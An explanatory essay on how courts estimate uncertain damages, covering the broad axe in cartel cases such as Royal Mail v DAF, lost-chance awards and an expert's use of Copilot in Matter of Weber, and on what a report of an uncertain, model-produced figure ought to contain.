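English judges call their version of this practice the "broad axe". The phrase comes from *Watson Laidlaw* (1914), a Scottish patent case in which Lord Shaw said that courts compensate people largely through "the exercise of a sound imagination and the practice of the broad axe". *Quantification of Damages in Competition Law* (Beard, 2023) traces how the idea spread to competition cases. In *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), the UK Supreme Court said that courts may have to give up precision, even when it is possible, if it would cost too much. The court also let defendants rely on broad-axe estimates when they argue that a claimant recovered part of an overcharge by raising its own prices.

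In *Mastercard Incorporated and others v Walter Hugh Merricks CBE* (2020), the UK Supreme Court applied the principle to a claim on behalf of UK consumers. Merricks argued that unlawful card fees had raised shop prices between 1992 and 2007. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist competition court, had blocked the claim, partly because the price data were incomplete. The Supreme Court treated this as the tribunal's most serious error, because a court must do its best with the evidence available. Otherwise a company that took a small amount from millions of people might never have to compensate them. Henderson Chambers (2021) quotes Lord Briggs as saying that a claimant who has shown some damage is entitled to have the court quantify it "almost ex debito justitiae", or almost as of right.

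Other legal systems have put the power to estimate in writing:

| Text | When it applies | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|
| German Code of Civil Procedure, section 287 | The parties dispute whether damage occurred or how large it was | Decide according to its own conviction, considering all the circumstances |
| Japanese Code of Civil Procedure, article 248 | Damage has occurred, but its nature makes the amount extremely difficult to prove | Set a reasonable amount based on the arguments and evidence as a whole |
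| EU Directive 2014/104 on competition damages, article 17(1) | The claimant has suffered harm, but precise quantification is practically impossible or excessively difficult | Estimate the amount |

The Japanese and EU texts relax the standard of proof only for the amount of damage, while the German text also relaxes it for whether damage occurred. German courts still apply a stricter standard, under section 286, to whether the defendant wronged the claimant. Article 17(2) of the EU directive makes damage easier to prove in cartel cases by presuming that cartels cause harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. None of the three texts specifies how a judge should choose a figure.

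### Damages for a lost chance

Sometimes the claimant has lost only a chance of gaining something. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager offered 12 acting jobs as prizes in a competition with thousands of entrants. Chaplin became one of 50 finalists, but the manager did not give her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. A jury awarded her £100, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award although nobody could say whether she would have won.

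The jobs paid between £3 and £5 a week for three years, or £624 on average. With 12 jobs for 50 finalists, an average finalist had a 24% chance of getting one, worth about £150. The jury did not have to explain its lower figure, but it may have reduced the amount because the winners would have had to work for their pay.

Paying the value of the chance is called proportional recovery. The alternative is to ask whether the claimant would more likely than not have received the benefit, and to award all of it or none of it:

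| Chance of receiving £100,000 | Proportional recovery | All-or-nothing proof |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | £40,000 | Nothing |
| 60% | £60,000 | £100,000 |

Proportional recovery makes defendants pay the right total across many claims. Suppose 100 people each lose a 40% chance of £100,000. About 40 of them would have received the money, so together they have lost about £4 million. Proportional recovery pays each person £40,000, or £4 million in total, while all-or-nothing proof pays them nothing. If the chance is 60%, they have lost about £6 million, but all-or-nothing proof pays them £10 million.

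But proportional recovery gives every individual the wrong amount. If 100 people each claim £100,000 and 40 of them are owed it, paying everyone 40% leaves those 40 people £60,000 short each and overpays the other 60 by £40,000 each, a total error of £4.8 million. All-or-nothing proof pays nobody, which is right for 60 people but leaves the other 40 short by £100,000 each, a total error of £4 million. Proportional recovery does better if large errors count for disproportionately more. Choosing between the two rules is the same as choosing between the mean and the median when setting a reserve.

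English courts generally refuse to award damages in proportion to a probability when the uncertainty is about a past medical fact. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital had failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been permanently disabled anyway, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the award. It reasoned that his hip either could or could not still have been saved when he reached the hospital, and that it more likely could not. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords voted three to two against compensating him for the lost chance.

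Some US states, including Massachusetts, allow damages for a lost chance of survival in medical negligence cases, while others, including Texas, do not. Supporters of proportional recovery say that without it, a doctor could treat patients with a 40% chance of survival carelessly and never have to pay for their deaths. Opponents worry that it would lead to partial awards in almost every medical claim, including many in which the doctor made no difference to the outcome.

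In commercial cases, English courts are more willing to value a chance that depended on what someone else would have done, but the chance must be real. Beard contrasts two decisions of the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In *Albion Water*, the Tribunal awarded £160,149.66 for the lost chance to supply water to another company. In *Enron*, it awarded nothing for the lost chance to deliver coal to a power station, because Enron had no "real or substantial prospect" of getting the contract.

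### Royal Mail v DAF

Courts make the fullest use of the broad axe when a claimant has certainly bought something but the experts disagree about what it should have cost. In 2016, DAF and four other truck manufacturers admitted to the European Commission that they had colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011. Royal Mail and the telecoms group BT, which had bought or leased many DAF trucks, sued DAF for the amount they said they had been overcharged. The Commission had not decided whether the cartel raised prices, so Royal Mail and BT had to prove that it did. Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal issues judgment in first Trucks damages claim* (2024) notes that this was the first UK trial based on the Commission's decision.

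The 2022 trial took 25 days, about 12 of them on expert evidence, and the experts' reports ran to thousands of pages. The claimants' expert, Harvey, and DAF's expert, Professor Neven, both used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several causes contributed to a change in price. Harvey estimated the average overcharge at 9.95% for Royal Mail and 11.1% for BT, which had bought more of its trucks in the early years. Neven estimated it at 0% for both.

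Most of the gap between the experts' estimates came from three choices. The experts differed on whether to calculate in pounds or euros, and on whether the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010 needed its own adjustment. They agreed that DAF earned higher margins when new emissions standards came in, but disagreed about whether the cartel was the reason.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal first found that there had probably been an overcharge. All the major European manufacturers had tried to restrict price competition for 14 years, and it was reasonable to expect that they had some success. The flaws in Harvey's work did not justify dismissing every positive estimate. The tribunal also criticised both experts for defending their positions without admitting their weaknesses, and found that their conclusions "were clearly influenced in favour of the commercial interests of their respective clients".

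It then had to choose a percentage. It thought neither expert was right on exchange rates, but that Neven had the better case. It was evenly split on the financial crisis and mostly agreed with Harvey on emissions. It declined to score the experts point by point because the result would have only "spurious accuracy", and put the overcharge at 5% for both claimants in every year.

The tribunal's findings lead to roughly that figure. The emissions premium made up about half a percentage point of Harvey's 9.95%. Harvey's chart showed the exchange-rate effect as slightly less than twice the financial-crisis effect, so if those two disputed effects explain the remaining 9.5 points, exchange rates account for about 6.2 points and the crisis for about 3.3. Allowing Harvey the whole emissions premium, half of the crisis effect and 40% of the exchange-rate effect gives about 4.6%.

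The 40% is a guess, because the tribunal did not say how much stronger Neven's case was. Using 30% instead gives a result of about 4.0%, and using 45% gives about 4.9%. Writing out the calculation would have shown DAF and the claimants which judgment mattered most and how much the answer depended on it, though the tribunal was right that it would look more exact than its inputs allow.

DAF also argued that the claimants had recovered any overcharge elsewhere, for example because trailers became cheaper when trucks became more expensive. Using a model, Neven first estimated that this effect would have offset about 25% of Royal Mail's loss and 51% of BT's. After Harvey criticised the model, those figures fell to 6% and 25%. The tribunal rejected DAF's argument. It also rejected the argument that damages should be reduced because the claimants had passed the cost on to their own customers, although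 one of its three members thought they had passed on some of it.

In a further ruling in May 2023, the Competition Appeal Tribunal converted the 5% into sums of money. Royal Mail received £15,702,463 for the overcharge and £19,400,249 for the cost of financing it. BT received £1,974,068 for the overcharge and £1,461,696 in interest. Each percentage point of overcharge was therefore worth about £7 million to Royal Mail, including financing. These sums are exact to the pound because they come from applying a round percentage to detailed purchase records, so their precision doesn't show how accurate the 5% was.

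### The appeal

DAF complained that the Competition Appeal Tribunal had never made the claimants prove the amount of their loss. The tribunal replied that the claimants had proved some loss in the ordinary way, and that it had then based the amount on all the evidence. It refused permission to appeal on this point, but the Court of Appeal considered the point and dismissed the whole appeal in February 2024.

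DAF had offered no evidence about how the cartel worked or what the company had gained from it. According to Clifford Chance's *In It for the Long Haul* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that DAF could not complain when the tribunal used the broad axe to fill a gap left by DAF's failure to provide evidence. BCLP (2024), the claimants' solicitors, report that the Supreme Court then refused to hear a further appeal. They also quote the Court of Appeal as finding it "inconceivable" that DAF would have stayed in the cartel for so long without a significant financial benefit.

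That is a good argument against 0%, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 3% and 8%. In a later case about computer screens, the claimants used it to argue that the overcharge must have been large. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Granville Technology Group Limited v LG Display Co Limited* (2026) because even an overcharge of about 5% could be well worthwhile on worldwide sales.

Clifford Chance summarise Lord Justice Green's suggestions for relying less on rough estimates of loss (the "broad axe"). The tribunal could ask a defendant early on whether it will disclose how the cartel operated, and warn that silence may count against it. It could require experts to say which internal documents they had seen and, if they had not asked for any, why not. It could also remind experts of their duty to change their opinions when the evidence changes.

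### Splitting the difference

An obvious objection to the 5% is that it looks like a compromise between the parties, since the midpoint between 0% and 9.95% is 4.98%. *Cutting the Baby in Half* (Marcos, 2023) alludes to the biblical story in which King Solomon proposes to divide a child between two women who both claim to be its mother.

If courts simply took the midpoint, both sides would gain by exaggerating. Each point that Royal Mail's expert added would have raised the award by half a point, or about £3.5 million. The gap between the experts' figures would then reflect how far each was prepared to exaggerate, not a statistical range of plausible values. Some arbitrators must choose one side's figure outright, as in Major League Baseball salary disputes, which discourages exaggeration because an extreme figure is likely to lose. A court can't easily adopt that rule, because it has to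 award the claimant's actual loss even when both sides' figures are wrong.

The tribunal in the truck case did give reasons for landing near the middle, and a strict midpoint would have given BT 5.55%. The computer-screen case is better evidence that English judges don't always split the difference. The claimants there were computer companies in liquidation that had bought screens during a price-fixing cartel between 2001 and 2006. The trial judge preferred the model of the defendants' expert and raised its results slightly to allow for two weaknesses:

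| Product | Defendants' expert | Claimants' figure on appeal | Midpoint | Trial judge | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 5.7% | 30.1% | about 18% | 8% | 10% |
| Notebooks | 2.4% | 21.7% | about 12% | 4% | 6% |

Both courts arrived at figures much closer to the defendants' expert's than to the midpoint. The claimants' higher figures had little effect because the judge rejected the assumptions behind them. The Court of Appeal also held that the judge did not have to blend the models, since there was no point in mixing a good model with ones he considered worse.

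### Different courts, different figures

The same case supports the objection that the sums are arbitrary. The Court of Appeal changed the trial judge's percentages because he had wrongly said that he was leaning towards a low award. It had almost no evidence of what he would otherwise have chosen, and it admitted to using the broad axe in "a more or less arbitrary way". It added two percentage points to every overcharge, which raised the figure for televisions by 14%, from 14% to 16%, but the figure for notebooks by 50%.

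The court also lowered the share of the overcharge that the claimants had passed on to their customers from 65% to 60%. Together, these small adjustments to two uncertain percentages made a large difference to this part of the damages. For monitors, the loss the claimants bore rose from 2.8% of the price (35% of 8%) to 4.0% (40% of 10%), an increase of 43%. For notebooks, it rose from 1.4% to 2.4%, an increase of 71%. These figures exclude interest and a separate claim for lost sales.

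The law firm Peters & Peters questions whether appeal judges should reset such figures when they have not heard the expert evidence. The court considered the alternatives worse, because the trial judge had already said he would change nothing and a new trial would have cost too much for the sums at stake.

Judges who hear different evidence about the same cartel can also reach different conclusions. US courts accepted that prices in the screen market adjusted slowly, but the English judge did not. Including slow adjustment would have raised the estimated overcharge on monitors from 5.7% to 30.1%. In an earlier English case about the power-cable cartel, *BritNed v ABB*, the judge refused to rely on averages across many projects because each project was unique. The tribunal in the London Array case used such averages as part of its evidence. The Court of Appeal saw no inconsistency, because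 the averages in *BritNed* had proved unreliable for reasons specific to that case.

Beard, who was DAF's barrister, doubts that courts use the broad axe consistently. He asks what principles should govern its use, and whether a claimant should have to prove at least a range for the loss. Both are fair questions, despite his professional interest in the answers. Appeals provide only a weak check, because an appeal court will not overturn a reasonable assessment just because it would have chosen another figure. In the computer-screen case, the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's choice of model "even if another judge might have reached a different conclusion".

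The main defence of estimation is that the alternatives also produce wrong figures. If a court required proof of an exact amount, a claimant who couldn't provide it would be awarded 0%, which the tribunal in the truck case had found to be probably wrong. A fixed percentage for every cartel would treat claimants alike, but it would overpay some and underpay others by amounts that the evidence could have reduced. These arguments justify making an estimate, but they don't justify omitting the range of figures that the judge considered reasonable, as the truck judgment did.

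### Which way to err

When the evidence supports a range of figures, a court could deliberately choose one near one end. In *Asda v Mastercard* (2017), Mr Justice Popplewell said that courts should "err on the side of under-compensation" when they lack precise evidence, because the award should reflect the uncertainty about the loss and the defendant should have the benefit of any doubt.

In *BritNed* in 2019, a case about a secret and dishonest cartel, the Court of Appeal rejected a rule of awarding too little and said courts should aim for the right amount "without erring in either direction". Such a rule would also mean that companies pay, on average, for less harm than they cause, which makes cartels more attractive. *Bigelow* suggests awarding too much instead, since it puts the risk of uncertainty on the wrongdoer. In the computer-screen case, the Court of Appeal mentioned deliberately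 over-compensating as a possible principle, but neither side had argued for it and *BritNed* appeared to rule it out.

A judge who aims for the right amount still has only a range of possible amounts. The Court of Appeal said that if no amount in the range is more likely than another, it would expect an award near the middle, unless there is a particular reason to choose differently. This minimizes the largest possible error and makes the risks to the two sides about equal.

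The condition matters because many losses are not spread evenly over their range. The damage from the leak in the previous section had a 90% range of £28,000 to £1.44 million. The midpoint of that range is about £734,000, but the mean is £411,000 and the median is £200,000. A court that awarded the midpoint would give more than the real loss in most such cases, and also on average.

The dispute over how much of the overcharge the computer companies had passed on shows how hard the principle is to apply. The trial judge found that the share was between 50% and 100%. He chose 65%, below the midpoint of 75%, which favoured the claimants because it meant they had borne more of the loss themselves. The Court of Appeal thought he had probably done so because shares close to 100% were unrealistic. But he had also written that he was erring towards under-compensation, so the court assumed that he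 would otherwise have chosen an even lower share, and reduced the figure to 60%.

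## What should a report of an uncertain figure contain?

The truck judgment gave no range for the overcharge, but the parties could read how the tribunal had arrived at 5%. In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court for wills and estates considered a figure that its author could not fully explain, because he had checked it with a language model.

### An estimate nobody could retrace

Michael Weber's estate passed a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas to a trust for his son Owen. Owen's aunt Susan, who ran the trust, sold the house in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have gained from putting the proceeds into a Vanguard index fund, and used Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, to cross-check his calculations.

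Under questioning, Ranson could not recall his prompt, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its answers. Nobody testified about whether the calculations allowed for fund fees or tax. McGraw, Ayoub and Afzali (2024), whose law firm represented the trustee, report in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* that Judge Jonathan Schopf then used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, and none matched Ranson's figure.

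Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing, in which a judge decides whether specialists in the field generally accept the method. Ranson insisted that specialists in his field did accept Copilot, but could not name a publication to support this.

In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman says he thinks a special duty for AI was unnecessary, because an expert who uses a spreadsheet also has to show the other side the assumptions and the numbers. That seems right, since omitting the prompt and the fees is the same kind of fault as omitting a spreadsheet. Goldman also thinks a spreadsheet would have done this job better.

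Repeating the question also could not reveal the larger error, because the judge used the same start date as Ranson, the end of 2004. The court found that the trust became responsible for the house only in January 2008. Copilot's three answers differ by only about 0.3%, but the later start would lower the result by more than a fifth. At the growth rate the answers imply, about 8.6% a year, it would fall from about $949,000 to about $736,000.

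### Later cases and proposed Rule 707

Courts have since looked more closely at how experts use AI. In a Connecticut case against Shell, an expert used an AI tool to find relevant documents among those the defendants handed over. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered more disclosure because an expert's method is "fair ground for discovery". According to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata*, the order covered prompts and queries but not every output, and it was on hold while another judge considered an objection.

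In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that an AI tool had made up, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). None of these disputes was about whether a model's range was well calibrated. They show what courts want to see, but not how much error courts would accept.

Under Rule 702, US federal courts already test an expert's methods, including any AI the expert relies on. The rule does not clearly apply if a party presents a model's answer through a witness who only typed in the question. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same tests to this "machine-generated" evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the drafting committee, writes that the public comments were mixed and that most commentators found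 the term "machine-generated" too broad.

In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft rule to artificial intelligence and added that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but it did not recommend adopting it. A senior committee sent the draft back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

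The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally cannot testify about what another person told them. Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI told them. Furman considers the rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a model.

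The explanatory note to draft Rule 707 lists useful checks, even if the rule never takes effect. A judge would consider whether the inputs were sufficient, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether somebody else could reproduce or audit the output. Ontario is preparing similar rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is reliable.

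### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

A claimant usually has to prove a loss before a court will estimate its amount. Schopf found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty, so the court did not need Ranson's calculation of damages.

A report should state separately how likely a loss is and how large it would be, because a single number can hide the difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a leak damaged a neighbour's wall, and any damage would cost about £20,000 to repair. The average is £12,000, but the actual cost will be either nothing or about £20,000. Someone who knows about the 60% chance can send a builder to check the wall for damage.

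Asking a language model "how much damage did the leak do?" presupposes that there was some. A log-normal distribution, though otherwise suited to costs, also rules out a loss of exactly zero. Balani and Panda found that the tone of a prompt can also sway a model's conclusion about whether an effect exists. It is therefore safer to ask first, in neutral words, whether there is an effect, and then to ask separately about its size.

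### The central figure and its range

The two sides in the Weber case measured different things. Owen's side compared the sale with what an investment would have earned. The trustee's side compared the sale price with what the property had cost, and by that measure the trust had made a profit. Ranson admitted he had not known about the difference. A range around either figure would not have helped a reader who did not know what the figure measured.

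A report should specify whether its central figure is a median or a mean, and what the amount includes, such as tax. For the leak that had a median loss of £200,000, the mean was £411,000, and a company could reasonably report either as its estimate.

A report that gives a range should also give the probability that the true value falls within it, and some evidence for the range. The trustee had stayed in the house on holiday without paying, and vaguely suggested a rent of $1,000 to $1,500. Schopf could not have used this to calculate damages, because nobody had provided evidence of actual rents or the dates of the stays. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests better support, such as tests that show a low error rate in similar circumstances.

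A report that gives a model's range should also state how often the model's ranges contained the true value in past cases. Those cases should involve the same subject and the same wording of the request, because this rate can vary with both.

"The model's 90% ranges contained 24 of the last 39 bills" is more useful than "the model is 90% sure". It shows how limited the evidence is, because 24 out of 39 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 45% to 75%. If there are no past cases, the report should state that.

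### Assumptions and the likely direction of error

In the truck case, three choices by the experts accounted for most of the gap between 0% and about 10%. If a report gives the effect of each important choice, a reader who disagrees with one can adjust the figure without starting again. Wolters Kluwer's *Is Arbitration a Probabilistic Game?*, a post about damages experts and machine learning, usefully suggests checking whether the tribunal could rerun the model with its own assumptions.

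Rerunning the estimate with one input changed at a time shows which assumptions move the figure. This is also more dependable than asking a language model which assumptions mattered, because a model's account of its reasoning can be misleading, as in the giraffe experiment by Betley and colleagues. The list of assumptions should be short, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can increase readers' trust.

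A report needs a separate entry for the direction of error because a judge or forecaster may already have allowed for it without saying by how much, as the trial judge did in the computer-screen case. Hidden allowances can also compound. If an analyst raises an estimate by 10% without saying so because past estimates ran low, and the manager does the same, the figure ends up 21% higher.

Models overestimate in some tasks and underestimate in others, so evidence about whether a figure is likely to be too high or too low has to come from comparable past estimates. The report should also mention any long upper tail, because the true value can then be further above the figure than below it, even when the estimates are unbiased.

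### Inputs that let someone else repeat the work

*Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (AICPA & CIMA, 2025), an accountants' article on the Weber case, advises experts who rely substantially on an AI query to record the platform, the prompt and the date. It also tells them not to base an opinion on the query, but to find and cite a proper source. The advice to cite a source is good for a fund's past returns, which anyone can look up, but it doesn't help with next year's repair bill, for which no such source exists.

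The prompt matters because its wording can change the answer. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the Ontario committee, gives Wilbur the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, as opposed to asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. The Ontario draft would not give the other side an automatic right to see prompts, since they may reveal legal strategy, but a judge could reject evidence from a party that kept them secret. The results of Vaccaro's anchoring experiments depended heavily on the set-up, which supports this caution about prompts.

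The report should cover every run, along with the model's version and settings and any documents it received. Truthfully disclosing the prompt that produced a figure may not be enough, because someone could have tried ten versions and reported only the lowest estimate.

A second person will rarely get exactly the same figure, and that alone is not a reason to reject the estimate. But the typical answer and the spread over, say, 20 runs should be similar. If they are, the reader knows the figure was not a fluke of one run, though all 20 answers could share a mistake, as Copilot's three answers did with the start date.

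### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts rarely learn what the true loss was. Nobody can observe the prices Royal Mail would have paid without the cartel, so nobody can check whether 5% was close. An appeal tests a judge's reasons, but a well-reasoned figure can still be far off. So legal practice is good evidence of what people ask for when they have to decide, but it can't show that a report with these contents will be more accurate. The case for including a track record rests mainly on forecasting research, where the outcomes eventually become known.

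Courts also resolve doubt against whoever is at fault, as in *Bigelow* and the truck case, but a planner usually has nobody to blame. If an owner has lost the records of past repairs, the planner should widen the range but has no reason to move it in anyone's favour.

The burden of proof also makes courts treat uncertain figures differently from accountants and planners. If there is only a 40% chance that a leak caused any damage, an English or US civil court would normally award nothing, but the company's accountant should still count 40% of the cost. A court may have to exclude a weak estimate, but a planner can give it a little weight, as Renda and colleagues did when they combined models' estimates with real observations.

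The most important difference may be that courts hear opposing experts. *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (Balisagar, 2026) argues that the distance between two independent experts' conclusions is a rough measure of how open a question is. The measure is very rough, since the tribunal in the truck case found that both experts' conclusions favoured their clients. But each expert had a reason to look for what the other had left out.

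A model's user usually has only the model's answer to go on. Balisagar asked a model which long-run prices to assume in a claim about an oil and gas contract, and it gave a competent list of the standard forecasters. It mentioned the International Energy Agency's poor record of forecasting renewable energy growth only after Balisagar asked for criticisms of the forecasters in a second prompt. A user who did not know to ask for criticisms would have had no sign that the first answer left this out.

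Asking another model only partly replaces an opposing expert. Balisagar cites a 2025 study of 21 models and 15,000 people in which the models' answers varied far less than the people's. The questions concerned everyday preferences, and Balisagar accepts that nobody has measured whether models' answers are similarly uniform in expert evidence. Still, different models can share a bias, so agreement between two models on £100,000 is weaker evidence than agreement between two surveyors who have not spoken to each other.

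Balisagar also advises experts to form a provisional view before they consult a model. An owner can do the same by writing down a rough estimate first. If the model's figure is very different, the owner has a reason to ask why.

### Other ways to report the figure

Some people would report a full distribution instead of a central figure and range. A Wolters Kluwer post argues for this in arbitration, where a private tribunal settles a dispute. An expert could simulate thousands of scenarios and show the tribunal how likely different losses are, which is more informative than a "best estimate".

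A distribution is the most flexible form, because a reader can get any quantile, the mean or the chance of passing a limit from it. But it also requires probabilities for extreme losses, where there is the least evidence. According to the post, 20 years of data may not include a 1-in-100-year event. The chance that they do is only about 18%.

Few tribunals would want to read a curve, so the post recommends translating it into statements such as "there is a 60% probability that the loss exceeds USD 100 million". These are easy to understand and suit decisions that depend on a limit, as when the company would lose its bank loan if its bill passed £1 million. But they do not determine an award, because a 60% chance of a loss above $100 million is compatible with a mean loss of $110 million or $300 million.

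The choice of threshold can also slant the message. For the leak with a median loss of £200,000, the neighbours could report a 72% chance that the loss is above £100,000, while the company reports a 72% chance that it is below £400,000. Both statements are true of the same distribution. The threshold should therefore come from the decision and be set before anyone sees the results. A model's probabilities are also not necessarily more reliable than its ranges, as the overconfident one-year guesses in LifeEval showed.

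Courts mostly give one figure with reasons, so everyone can act on the same number and the losing side can challenge the reasoning. This form is much less suitable for language models, because they can produce fluent reasons for almost any figure. It also gives readers no way to work out a different figure for a different purpose.

For most decisions, a few quantiles are a good compromise. They give much of the information in the full distribution without depending on its extremes. If the reader's decision depends on a limit, the report can also give the probability of crossing it.

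### One estimate reported three ways

Suppose a model estimates that repairing a storm-damaged roof will cost £100,000, with a 90% range of £80,000 to £120,000. The owner has the bills for 39 similar repairs. The same model estimated the cost of each from the same prompt, always with a range of 20% either side of the estimate.

The owner divides each bill by its estimate and sorts the 39 ratios from smallest to largest. The 2nd is 0.79, the 20th is 1.10, the 32nd is 1.30 and the 38th is 1.53. The new repair's ratio is equally likely to take any of 40 places among them, by the same ranking argument as in conformal correction. It therefore has a 36 in 40 chance of falling between 0.79 and 1.53. Multiplying these ratios by £100,000 gives a 90% range of £79,000 to £153,000 and a median of £110,000. The fuller report could then read:

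| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | A builder has confirmed that the storm damaged the roof. Nobody knows yet whether it also cracked the chimney, and the figure does not include the chimney. |
| Central figure | £110,000 including tax. This is the median: the bill is as likely to be higher as lower. |
| Range | £79,000 to £153,000, with 90% probability. There is a one in five chance of more than £130,000. These figures come from 39 past repairs. The model's own 90% ranges contained 24 of those bills. |
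| Main assumptions | Standard tiles. Handmade tiles would raise the central figure to £138,000. The roof area is 200 square metres; 240 would raise the figure to £128,000. |
| Direction of error | The bill was higher than the model's estimate in 27 of 39 cases. The central figure already allows for this. A large overrun is still more likely than an equally large saving. |
| Inputs | Attached: model version, date, prompt, drawings, the results of every run and the list of past repairs. |

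Suppose the owner wants to set money aside, and a shortfall costs four times as much per pound as an excess. The quantile rule then points to the 80th percentile. An owner who sees only "£100,000" has little choice but to reserve that amount. An owner who sees the model's original range might treat it as a bell curve and calculate an 80th percentile of £110,000. The fuller report gives £130,000 directly. The past repairs show how often each reserve would have been too small, after scaling the bills to an estimate of £100,000:

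| What the owner reads | Reserve | Past bills above the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | £100,000 | 27 of 39 |
| Uncorrected range | £110,000 | 19 of 39 |
| Fuller report | £130,000 | 7 of 39 |

The owner can sensibly calculate a reserve from the uncorrected range, but that reserve would have fallen short about half the time instead of one time in five.

The form of the report also affects how the owner judges a builder's offer to do the work for a fixed £125,000. The offer looks 25% too expensive next to the bare number, and it is above the top of the uncorrected range. The fuller report shows that an open-ended bill has more than a one in five chance of exceeding that price, so the offer may be worth taking. It also gives the owner a reason to ask the builder about tiles first, because the choice of tiles alone moves the central figure by £28,000.

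Some decisions need less detail. If the owner only has to choose between repairing the roof and abandoning a building that would be worth £900,000 once repaired, the number alone is enough.
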